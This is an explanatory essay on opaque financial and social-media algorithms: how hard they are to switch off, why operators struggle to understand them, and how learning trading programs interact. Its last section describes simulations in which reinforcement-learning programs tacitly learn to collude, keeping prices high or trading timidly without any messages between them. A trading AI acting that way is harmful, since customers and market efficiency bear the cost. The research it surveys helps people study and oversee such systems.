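# Opaque algorithms in finance and social media that are hard to switch off

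## Which systems are meant, and what does switching one off involve?

Algorithms handle much of the trading on financial markets and determine most of what people see on social media. These programs place orders, measure risk, carry out tasks or rank posts. They cause concern when they are both opaque and entrenched. A program is opaque when some party (a user, the firm running it or a supervisor) cannot find out how it reaches its outputs or what it will do next. It becomes entrenched as other systems, contracts, skills and habits come to depend on it, which makes it harder to remove. A firm can drop an opaque program that nobody depends on, and its engineers can repair an indispensable one if they understand it. When a program is both opaque and entrenched, its faults may go unnoticed until it has become too hard to remove.

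The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), raised this worry before these systems existed, in a 1960 essay in *Science* called "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He argued that machines are in principle open to human criticism, but that a machine much faster than its operators may finish before they understand what it is doing. He compared the operators to a driver who reacts too late to avoid a wall. A year later, in the second edition of his book *Cybernetics*, he added that an off switch only helps people who know that the time to use it has come. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in *Science* that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out what people put into it. But the argument about speed doesn't depend on machines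 having a will, because a program can do harm just by repeating a mistaken instruction ten thousand times before anyone notices.

The banking crisis of 2008 added the idea of dependence. Regulators had long described some banks as "too big to fail". On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Banks in several countries had bought protection from AIG against losses on mortgage-linked securities, and its collapse would have left them to bear those losses themselves. Economists began to describe firms as "too interconnected to fail", meaning that their collapse could bring down others. The claim that some algorithms are too integrated to switch off applies this idea to software. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can fail over a weekend against the wishes of everyone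 involved, while a firm can prepare for years to retire software and choose the date.

### Four families of system

A trading algorithm is a program that decides when, where, at what price or in what quantity to place orders in a market. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy half a million shares in one company. Ordering them all at once would drive up the price. Its broker's algorithm therefore splits the purchase into hundreds of small orders and spreads them over the day, following the usual pattern of trading, to get a price close to the day's average. A program like this can be fairly simple and need not use machine learning.

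Risk and portfolio platforms are less directly involved in the market. The best known is Aladdin, which the asset manager BlackRock built for its own use and also sells to other investors. It records what a client owns, estimates how much those holdings would lose if, say, interest rates rose by a percentage point, and handles the paperwork and orders that follow from the client's decisions. People still choose the investments, but they consult the platform's figures when they do.

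An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal without a human approving each step. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, says agents can already search across products, manage payments and investments, and transact with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) mentions several pilots of agent-led payments among the applications to the FCA's testing programmes. It also summarises a November 2026 speech by Jonathan Hall, who was then leaving the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall called this a "new age of delegation" but did not think the underlying risk was new. Clients have always had to worry that whoever acts for them will pursue something other than what they asked for.

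Recommender systems select and order the posts, videos or products a user sees. TikTok's For You feed, for example, starts with a pool of candidate videos and predicts how likely the user is to finish, like or share each one. It combines these predictions into a score for each video and uses the scores to pick what plays next. The user's response becomes data for later predictions.

### How an order book works

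Most share trading runs through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that have not yet been matched. If the highest price anyone will pay for a share is £9.99 and the lowest anyone will accept is £10.01, the two-pence gap is called the spread. A buyer who wants shares immediately has to take the cheapest offers to sell, then the next cheapest, until the order is complete.

Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, traders that continuously offer to buy and sell so that others can trade at once. A market maker that buys at £9.99 and sells at £10.01 earns the 2p spread. It loses money when the price moves before it can update its offers. If bad news cuts the share's value to £9.50 while the market maker's offer to buy at £9.99 is still in the book, faster traders will sell to it at the old price. Market makers therefore use algorithms that revise their quotes many times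 a second. When prices turn erratic, the safest choice for each market maker is to widen its spread or cancel its quotes.

The table gives an invented example of how market makers affect everyone else when they cancel their orders. It lists the number of shares on offer at each price before and after they cancel.

| Price per share | On offer with market makers | On offer without them |
|---|---|---|
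| £10.01 | 200 | 50 |
| £10.02 | 400 | 0 |
| £10.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| £10.40 | 400 | 400 |

Someone who buys 500 shares in the full book takes 200 at £10.01 and 300 at £10.02, and pays £5,008. In the thin book the same buyer takes 50 at £10.01, 50 at £10.05 and 400 at £10.40, and pays £5,163. The last traded price has jumped by almost 4%, although the company's value hasn't changed. The thin book has lost liquidity, which is the ease with which people can trade an asset quickly without moving its price much. Liquidity comes largely from other traders' willingness to leave offers in the book, and they can withdraw those offers in milliseconds.

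A price jump like this can also set off further trades, because other algorithms use the last price as information and some will buy when it rises. When many traders or agents act the same way at the same time, which economists call herding, they use up the remaining offers and amplify the move.

### Pause, withdrawal and retirement

Switching off a system can mean different things. A pause stops it for a limited time, as when an exchange halts trading in one share for five minutes. Withdrawal means that one firm or user stops using it while everyone else continues, as when an insurer leaves Aladdin or a teenager deletes TikTok. Retirement removes it for everyone.

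The same system can be easy to switch off in one sense and hard in another. Electronic share trading stops every weekend on most stock exchanges and hardly anyone minds, but retiring it would mean rebuilding the market on some other basis. A social media user can technically leave a feed within a minute but can't pause it for anyone else.

Whichever of these somebody wants, three obstacles can stand in the way, and they call for different remedies.

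The first is that no technical means exists. This matters most for a pause, where seconds may count. If a market maker's program crashes, its offers can stay in the book for others to trade against unless the exchange cancels them automatically. A useful kill switch, the control that stops a system from acting further, has to cancel waiting orders as well as block new ones. Even then, the firm still owns whatever the program bought. If an AI agent has access rights to several systems, somebody has to revoke all of them. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, 65% said that they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. That figure covers all industries, comes from a consultancy's press release, and reflects what leaders believe about their controls, which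 is weaker evidence than a test. As Wiener pointed out, a halt button is also of limited use to someone who can't see when to press it, and only 52% applied live monitoring to most or all of their agents.

Withdrawal is more often difficult because there is no substitute, or no way to move years of records into one. Retirement may be difficult because there is no list of where the program runs, and nobody can remove every copy without knowing that.

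The person who wants to use a control may also lack the legal authority to do so. A firm can stop its own algorithm. An exchange can halt its own market but not a rival's, and a supervisor has only the powers that a legislature gave it, usually within one country. Contracts can delay a withdrawal through notice periods or, for some market makers, a commitment to an exchange to keep quoting for a set share of the day. Authority is scarcest for retirement. For example, nobody owns algorithmic trading as a whole, so ending it would take legislation, and a ban in one country would probably push some of the trading into others. Responsibility is easier to assign than the power to stop a system. Four British regulators, including the FCA, declared in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it, Legal 500 reports. A harmed customer therefore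 knows whom to blame, but the declaration does not by itself let an outsider halt the agent.

Even when someone has both the control and the authority to switch a system off, doing so may cost more than anyone is willing to pay. In the order-book example, the market makers avoid a loss by cancelling their quotes, and the buyer pays £155 more. By contrast, a firm that withdraws from a shared platform pays the whole cost of moving, while much of the benefit of a less concentrated market goes to others, so we should expect too few firms to leave. Economists speak of lock-in when leaving costs more than staying, even though another system would have been the better choice at the start. Retirement probably has the largest total cost, but it also allows the most time to prepare, and a cost that would be ruinous in one night can be tolerable over ten years. In all these cases, the cost is lower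 if there is a fallback, meaning a person, process or second system that takes over when the main one stops. The FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options for their AI systems, according to The Paypers.

"Too integrated to switch off" is a claim about cost. The operator of a profitable system can easily present it as a claim about what is technically possible, and has a reason to do so, because being unable to switch a system off is a better excuse than being unwilling to pay for it.

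### How far AI had spread in UK finance by October 2026

All this would matter less if few firms used AI, or if they used it only for trivial tasks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) provides fairly good recent evidence for Britain. It is the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank and the FCA, which they published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers responded, and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents.

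Of the 196, 86% used AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put the share at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The share has plausibly risen since then, but the 11-point difference is not a reliable measure of the increase because both the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed before the next survey.

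The 86% figure also doesn't describe the sector as a whole. Participation was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and firms with something to report may be likelier to take part. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a different official survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Some of the gap comes from the inclusion of real estate and some from firm size, since larger firms across the economy adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The regulators' sample may still be more useful for assessing dependence, provided it captures the firms whose failure would hurt others. AI use is concentrated even within that sample. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with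 the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material.

The findings on agents come from the 105 full responses. According to DIGIT, 80% of these firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. That 2% is two firms, so two different respondents could have doubled the figure or reduced it to zero.

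Many firms have agents that do more than give advice. Supporting human decisions was the most common use, at 80% of firms, but 46% had systems that could execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. (The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent.) The survey also counts tools that only make suggestions for a person to carry out, which are not agents under the stricter definition above. The 80% therefore probably overstates how many firms have handed over any action, while the 2% leaves out a good deal of action taken without a person approving each step.

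Firms were most cautious about uses that move money. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). EY found that 21% of organisations across industries let agents initiate financial transactions, but it surveyed different respondents and asked different questions, so its higher figure doesn't really conflict with the 9%.

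It is less clear whether British firms could manage without their AI. Head Topics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, a short German summary of a newspaper report, says that the surveyed firms do not yet regard the technology as critical to their business. If so, most of them should still be able to cope with pausing it. This evidence is weak, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the same firms rate some of their systems as highly material. More than half of those systems come from outside suppliers.

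These percentages don't measure how much of the market already runs without a person approving each order. The pension fund's order-splitting program sends its hundreds of orders unattended, and so do the market makers' quoting programs. A survey of AI need not count these programs if they follow fixed rules without machine learning, so a bank could truthfully report that no AI agent executes its trades on a day when software placed nearly all of its orders.

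## Why can these systems be hard to understand, even for their operators?

A program can confuse its users but be clear to the engineers who wrote it, so a complaint about opacity has to specify who can't understand what. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in "How the Machine 'Thinks'", a 2016 article in *Big Data & Society*. Firms keep some programs secret. Many people lack the technical knowledge to understand a program even when they can see its code. Machine-learning models can also be so large, and so unlike human reasoning, that even experts with full access can't follow them.

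A financial firm that rents a model from a supplier often can't inspect it or stop it from changing. Financial programs can also interact in ways that none of their operators foresaw, even when the operators understand each program well on its own.

### Secrecy and technical knowledge

Secrecy hides a program from customers, competitors and the public, while the firm that runs it can see all of it. Firms often have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a strategy that exploits a pattern in share prices makes money only while few others trade on it. The finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) examined 97 patterns that academics had found to predict share returns. Investors trading on them would have earned 58% less after publication than in the period the original researchers had studied. McLean and Pontiff attributed at most 26 percentage points of that drop to patterns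 that had partly been flukes, which leaves about 32 points attributable to investors who read the research and copied it.

Competitors can also exploit a strategy without copying it. An index fund has to buy whatever shares join its index, and everyone knows roughly when. Traders buy those shares first and sell them to the fund at a higher price. Antti Petajisto estimated in 2011 that this cost funds tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at least 0.21% to 0.28% of their assets a year. A pension fund that splits its order into hundreds of pieces is trying to keep traders from getting ahead of it in the same way.

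These reasons for keeping a strategy from competitors are much weaker for a supervisor who has a duty of confidentiality, so the obvious remedy is to let supervisors inspect it in private. Publication makes more sense where secrecy protects little, although the published code for a social media feed can omit the trained weights that determine the ranking.

Disclosure also does little for people who can't interpret what they receive. Most borrowers couldn't understand their lender's code, and neither could many of the lender's directors. They need training, an expert acting for them, or an explanation in terms they can use. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA criticised firms that gave consumers technical explanations they could not understand. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes a more successful approach, in which a firm used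 AI to reword its replies to complaints and first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The test showed that people could understand the output, but not how the model produced it.

### Models too large to follow

Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, with 32% of reported uses. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Anyone can read a single tree, which might split applicants by whether they earn more than £30,000 and then by whether they have missed a payment. But a model with 500 trees and eight end points per tree has 4,000 end points, and every score is the sum of the values at 500 of them. Each step can be inspected and understood, but there are too many for anyone to keep in mind at once.

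A neural network can be hard to understand even when all of its internal numbers are available. Burrell used the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task into parts that people would recognise, so a complete list of its numbers doesn't explain how it identifies a digit.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) builds on Burrell to separate systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A model may be opaque in practice because it is too big to review in the time available, especially if its developers retrain it every few weeks and each version is obsolete before anyone has finished examining it. Systems that are opaque in principle are beyond any human's understanding. Wood and Rebera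 argue that virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Calling them opaque in principle seems too strong for a model that a bank holds on its own computers. Even if the bank can never fully describe the model in words, it can rerun any decision as often as it likes, changing one input and watching what happens to the output.

Explanation methods make such experiments systematic. In the 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI had at least one such method, and 64% used Shapley values.

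### A loan decision explained with Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members according to what each contributed. Computer scientists later applied it to models, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised it in 2017 with a method called SHAP. The inputs take the place of the team members. The winnings are the gap between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction. The share of input *i* is

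$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, *n* is their number, and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*. *v(S)* is the model's average prediction when we know only the inputs in *S*, so the square bracket is the change in that average when we also learn *i*. The fraction weights each group so that the result is the average change over every order in which we could learn the inputs.

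Take an invented lender whose model predicts default from two facts, whether an applicant has high debt and whether she has missed a payment.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 4% | 14% |
| High debt | 10% | 40% |

Suppose a quarter of past applicants fall in each cell. The average prediction is then 17%. A new applicant with high debt and a missed payment gets 40%, and the lender wants to divide the extra 23 points between the two facts. If we know only that her debt is high, the average prediction is 25%, halfway between 10% and 40%. If we know only about the missed payment, it is 27%. With two inputs there are just two orders to average:

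$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(25-17) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-27) = 10.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(27-17) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-25) = 12.5$$

The two values add up to 23, as they always must, and the missed payment comes out as the main reason.

Clearing her debt would lower the applicant's predicted risk by 26 points, from 40% to 14%, though she might conclude that it would fall by only 10.5. Starting from the lowest risk of 4%, high debt alone adds 6 points and a missed payment alone adds 10. The other 20 points come from the two together, and the Shapley formula splits them between the debt and the missed payment. To find out what a change would do, the lender has to run the model again with the changed input, and even that shows only how the prediction changes. If an illness caused both the debt and the missed payment, and a relative pays off the debt, the predicted risk will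 drop even though the applicant is still too ill to work.

When inputs are correlated, the explanation can also depend on how *v(S)* is calculated. Suppose the lender also records unarranged overdrafts, that exactly the people who missed a payment had one, and that the model never uses this fact. One common method varies the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, which gives the overdraft a value of zero and leaves the other two values unchanged. The other common method takes into account what the known inputs reveal about the unknown ones. Because an overdraft reveals a missed payment, those two now get about 5.8 points each, and debt gets 11.3. Debt has become the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed, and a quarter of the explanation goes to a fact that the model never uses. This matters in the United States, where the law requires lenders to tell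 rejected applicants the principal reasons. But varying the inputs independently can require predictions about people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

The Shapley values also don't show whether conditions have changed. Suppose the lender's records come from years when interest rates were near 1%, and rates then rise to 6%. High debt is now far riskier, but the model still predicts 40% and the Shapley values still add up to 23, even if the true risk is 70%.

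The method is still useful, because a developer who finds postcodes near the top of the list in thousands of decisions knows where to look for a problem. But the exact calculation covers every possible group of inputs, and a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion groups, so firms usually rely on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

### Readable models or better tests?

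Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should use models people can understand rather than rely on explanations of opaque ones. In her 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead", she argues that an explanation matching a model in every case would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. She also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

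One of Cynthia Rudin's examples of a readable model is a list of three rules, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team entered a readable model of credit risk and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

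Other comparisons are less favourable to readable models. When Stefan Lessmann and colleagues (2015) tried 41 methods on eight sets of credit data, several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, the traditional and fairly readable method. The gap may be larger for share prices. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020) found that their best neural network explained 0.40% of the monthly variation in the returns of individual American shares, compared with 0.16% for a linear model with three inputs. Both figures are tiny, but a tiny edge in trading can be worth a lot of money. The comparison probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because the network also had hundreds more inputs.

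The best argument against Rudin is that we accept opacity elsewhere when the results are good. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. By the same reasoning, a bank should test whether its model treats customers well and worry less about how the model works. The FCA seems to partly agree. Lewis Silkin reports that the regulator accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, and that it is concerned about firms that explain how a model works instead of demonstrating good outcomes. But the FCA's examples of good practice, listed by National Law Review, include controls to ensure that firms can explain decisions.

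Testing these systems by their outcomes also has limits. A lender waits months or years to see who defaults, and it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Trading results arrive daily, but the conditions that matter most are rare. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) note in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. A model with ten years of excellent results may therefore never have been through one.

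A mistaken rule can also improve a model's test results. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) built a readable model to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death and noticed that it treated asthma as lowering that risk. The hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. The rule was accurate on the hospitals' records, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the model. A readable credit model contains no more information about the next crisis than a black box trained on the same data, but people can look at its rules and consider whether they would still hold in a crisis.

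For ordinary lending, then, Rudin's position looks right as a default: a bank that wants a black box should have to show what it gains over the best readable model it could build. Many bankers start from the other end. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders would use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and without monitoring the argument from good outcomes is hard to sustain. (The software company SAS, which sells such tools, co-produced the study with Microsoft.)

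Rudin's remedy is also unavailable for a growing share of systems. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots, made up 56% of the AI systems that British firms reported in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin. Nobody knows how to build a large language model whose workings a person can read like a list of rules, so operators have to rely mostly on testing. Wood and Rebera would add the trained judgement of the person using the system, such as a guard who checks the video and sees that the "threat" is unarmed. A loan officer has time for that kind of check, but Wood and Rebera acknowledge that no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading.

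### Models that a firm rents

A model is harder for a bank to examine when it runs on a supplier's computers. The bank can send in questions and get back answers, but it usually can't inspect the training data or the weights, and the supplier may replace the model with a new version. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version followed an instruction to reason step by step less often. A user who had tested the system in March would have had no reason to expect the drop.

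British firms admit that they understand third-party AI systems less well than their own. In 2024, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI told the Bank of England and the FCA that they had only a "partial understanding" of the technology, while 34% claimed a complete one. The regulators attributed this largely to third-party models. These figures are firms' own assessments, and some were presumably too generous. More than twice as many AI users had a method for explaining their systems as claimed to understand them completely.

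The Bank of England's 2026 survey findings, as reported by Lewis Silkin, measure something different, so they can't show whether understanding has improved. They do show that 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built themselves, compared with 24% for AI they got from others. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500.

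A bank can reasonably rely on a contract for some services, such as electricity, because everyone notices a power cut. But a supplier's model can get slightly worse at spotting fraud for months before anyone notices. A useful contract would therefore give the bank notice of changes, a right to audit and the option of staying on a fixed version for some time, and the bank would rerun its own test cases whenever the version changed. Small customers may struggle to get such terms. The Bank of England (2026) reports that several participants in roundtables on AI wanted it to bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for suppliers. A bank can also download a model whose developer has published the weights and run it on its own machines. It can then freeze the model and experiment on it, but the model is still too large to follow.

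### Programs that react to one another

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. He watched the prices for several days and worked out the rules. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to slightly undercut it. The other seller's program charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, perhaps because that seller didn't have the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order. Each rule is simple and makes sense on its own. Together they raised the price by about 27% per round, enough to turn $100 into more than $23 million in about 52 rounds. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody intervened.

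Neither program was secret from its owner, too technical or too large to understand, and inspecting either one alone would have revealed little wrong. But the two programs were reacting to each other in a loop, and each seller could see only its own half. Traders face the same problem with thousands of programs. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, the programs' combined reactions helped send American share prices down and back up within minutes.

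The economists Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish between exogenous and endogenous risk, following earlier work by Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin. Exogenous risk comes from outside the market, like the weather, and a firm can estimate it from past prices. Endogenous risk comes from the way market participants respond to each other. It hardly shows in calm times but appears under extreme stress, when everyone tries to protect themselves at once, so a model trained on ordinary days will tend to miss it. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems that deal with other AI systems to have much the same trouble as humans, including the rush to sell before others do.

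The problem can also arise inside a single firm. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which one agent analyses the market, another places the trades and a supervising agent settles conflicts between them. It lists the opacity of such joint decisions among the main open problems. Opacity within a firm should be easier to deal with than opacity between firms, because one company owns all the agents and can record every message, test the agents together and replace them one at a time.

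Explaining a single model doesn't show how different firms' programs interact. That requires seeing many traders' orders at once, which in practice means an exchange or a supervisor has to do it. With those records it can reconstruct a crash afterwards, but predicting one is much harder. Past orders show how the programs behaved under the conditions at the time, and firms change their programs as competitors and rules change. A realistic simulation would need the current programs, which firms have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

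## What changes when trading systems learn their own strategies?

Either of the two Amazon booksellers could have read its program's pricing rule, but a firm whose trading program learns from experience has no such rule to read. The firm chose what to reward, and the program found a strategy that earned the reward. This makes it even harder to predict how several firms' programs will interact. Economists worry that the programs might learn to compete less with each other, keeping profits high at other people's expense, or all trade the same way at once.

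To buy the pension fund's half a million shares using written rules, the broker gives the program a schedule, such as buying 2% of the total every ten minutes and never paying more than £10.20 a share. The program works out only the details of each order, which the broker can predict from the market data.

A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error. A broker gives it a set of permitted orders, some market information and a score, such as the average price paid, and the program learns which order to place in each situation. The broker knows what the program can't do and what earns it a good score, but not what strategy it will learn. The economist Itay Goldstein says in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) that such strategies are hard to predict because they respond to changing market conditions. The broker can freeze the trained program and test it on past situations, but those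 tests go out of date if the program keeps learning while it trades.

An agent built on a language model gets tools for reading news and placing orders, and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "buy half a million shares by Friday without moving the price much". It has to work out what "much" means and whether a profit warning on Wednesday changes the job. In *Can large language models trade*, Lopez Lira writes that this kind of trading has "no clear rules or objective function". The broker can predict the general direction of the trading but may get different orders from the same instruction on different days. The broker can still set a hard limit on orders, enforced outside the model, that works the same way whatever the model proposes.

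Learning systems are already used in real markets, though mostly in limited roles. American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Most evidence about how learning systems affect each other when they trade therefore comes from simulations.

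### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Many of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action. The entry estimates the profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation, including profit in later rounds. Each round the program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but now and then it tries one at random. It then corrects the entry for what it has just done:

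$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\pi + \rho \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and *π* is the profit it brought. The action leads to a new situation *s′*, and the last term is the highest entry for that situation. The number *α* is the weight on the latest experience, and *ρ* is the value today of a pound earned next round.

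Suppose two market makers, A and B, each quote either a narrow or a wide spread. Customers prefer the narrow one, so a market maker that undercuts its rival takes all the business. The profits per round are invented:

| | B quotes narrow | B quotes wide |
|---|---|---|
| A quotes narrow | £4 each | A £12, B £0 |
| A quotes wide | A £0, B £12 | £10 each |

Each program stores only whether the two quotes matched in the last round, so its table has four entries. To keep the arithmetic simple, *α* and *ρ* are both one half. The two programs have been competing for some time, and both quote narrow spreads. Whether or not the last quotes matched, the entry for a narrow spread has settled at 8 (£4 now plus half of 8) and the entry for a wide one at 4 (nothing now plus half of 8).

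Then, after a round in which the quotes matched, both programs happen to try a wide spread in the same round. If each picks at random in one round out of ten, this will happen about once in 400 rounds. Each earns £10, and its entry for a wide spread becomes ½ × 4 + ½ × (10 + ½ × 8) = 9. Because 9 is more than 8, both quote wide again in the next round. The entry rises to 11.75, then about 13.8, and approaches 20.

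Now A tries a narrow spread. It earns £12 and B earns nothing, which raises A's entry for a narrow spread from 8 to 12, still well below 20. B's entry for a wide spread drops from 20 to 12. The quotes now differ, and when they do, a narrow spread still has the highest entry in both tables, so both programs quote narrow for one round and earn £4 each. The quotes then match again, and both programs return to wide spreads. A has earned £16 over the two rounds, instead of the £20 it would have made without undercutting. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody programmed either one to punish the other, yet customers now pay the pair £20 a round, up from £8.

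The programs needed some luck to settle on wide spreads. If A had undercut B straight after the first joint experiment, B's entry for a wide spread would have fallen from 9 to 6.5, and both would have gone back to competing. Researchers therefore run the same simulation many times and report averages.

"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello (2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Two Q-learning programs sold similar products and chose among 15 prices each round, knowing only the prices from the round before. Each program kept a table with an entry for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 possible situations, or 3,375 entries in all. Each product cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and a cartel about 1.92. On a scale from the competitive profit (0%) to the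 cartel profit (100%), average profits were between 70% and 90% for most settings of the learning process. In the main example, they were 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and his colleagues forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices rose back to their earlier levels over the next several rounds. This is the same pattern of punishment and forgiveness as in the spread example.

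### Two routes to collusion in trading

Informed traders would collude by trading less than if they competed, which would look different from a price cartel. Suppose two speculators learn that a share is worth £1.20 more than its market price, and every 1,000 shares they buy push that price up by 1p. If they compete, each buys 40,000 shares. The price rises by 80p, and each makes 40p a share, or £16,000. If both hold back and buy 30,000, the price rises by only 60p and each makes £18,000. Each has a strong incentive to cheat, because a speculator who bought 45,000 while the other bought 30,000 would make £20,250. Everyone else loses when both hold back, because the market price stops 60p short of the share's value instead of 40p.

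In the working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which Q-learning programs learned their own trading strategies. In the main experiments, two programs knew the asset's value each round and chose among 15 order sizes. Other simulated traders bought and sold at random, which the researchers call noise. A third group, of long-term investors, bought when the price fell below its usual level and sold when it rose above, regardless of why it had moved. A market maker set the price from the total flow of orders. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and counted a simulation as finished only when the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive rounds.

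The programs earned more than competing traders would, in two ways. One arose when noise was low and there were many long-term investors, because the price then showed whether somebody had traded too aggressively. The programs learned to trade modestly while the price stayed near its expected level, and to trade aggressively for a while after it strayed, which cut everyone's profits. The researchers confirmed this by adding a sudden burst of random orders to the market, which set off the same aggressive trading.

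When noise was high, or long-term investors were scarce, prices were too uninformative for anyone to detect cheating. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because the programs had learned badly. Suppose a program places a large order just as the random traders happen to buy the same asset. The price shoots up, the program loses heavily, and it gives large orders a low entry in its table. It then avoids large orders, so it never gets the results that would correct the entry. A lucky large order doesn't cause a comparable error, because the program repeats it and the later results soon correct the average. Over time the programs stop trading aggressively altogether. Dou and his co-authors call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the first route.

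In both cases the market became less liquid and prices were less informative about what assets were worth. But a supervisor couldn't treat the two the same way, because less noise reduces the learning error but makes the punishment strategy easier to sustain. A lower *α*, which makes a program forget more slowly, also reduces the learning error but makes training much longer.

Collusion is an odd name for the second case, because each program is missing profits that a rival with a better program should be able to take. Dou and colleagues reply with an extension in which the programs also choose how sophisticated their learning is. The programs may all settle on cruder methods, even though any one of them could gain by upgrading alone. This reply is less convincing for real markets, where people at competing firms choose the methods and new firms can enter with better ones.

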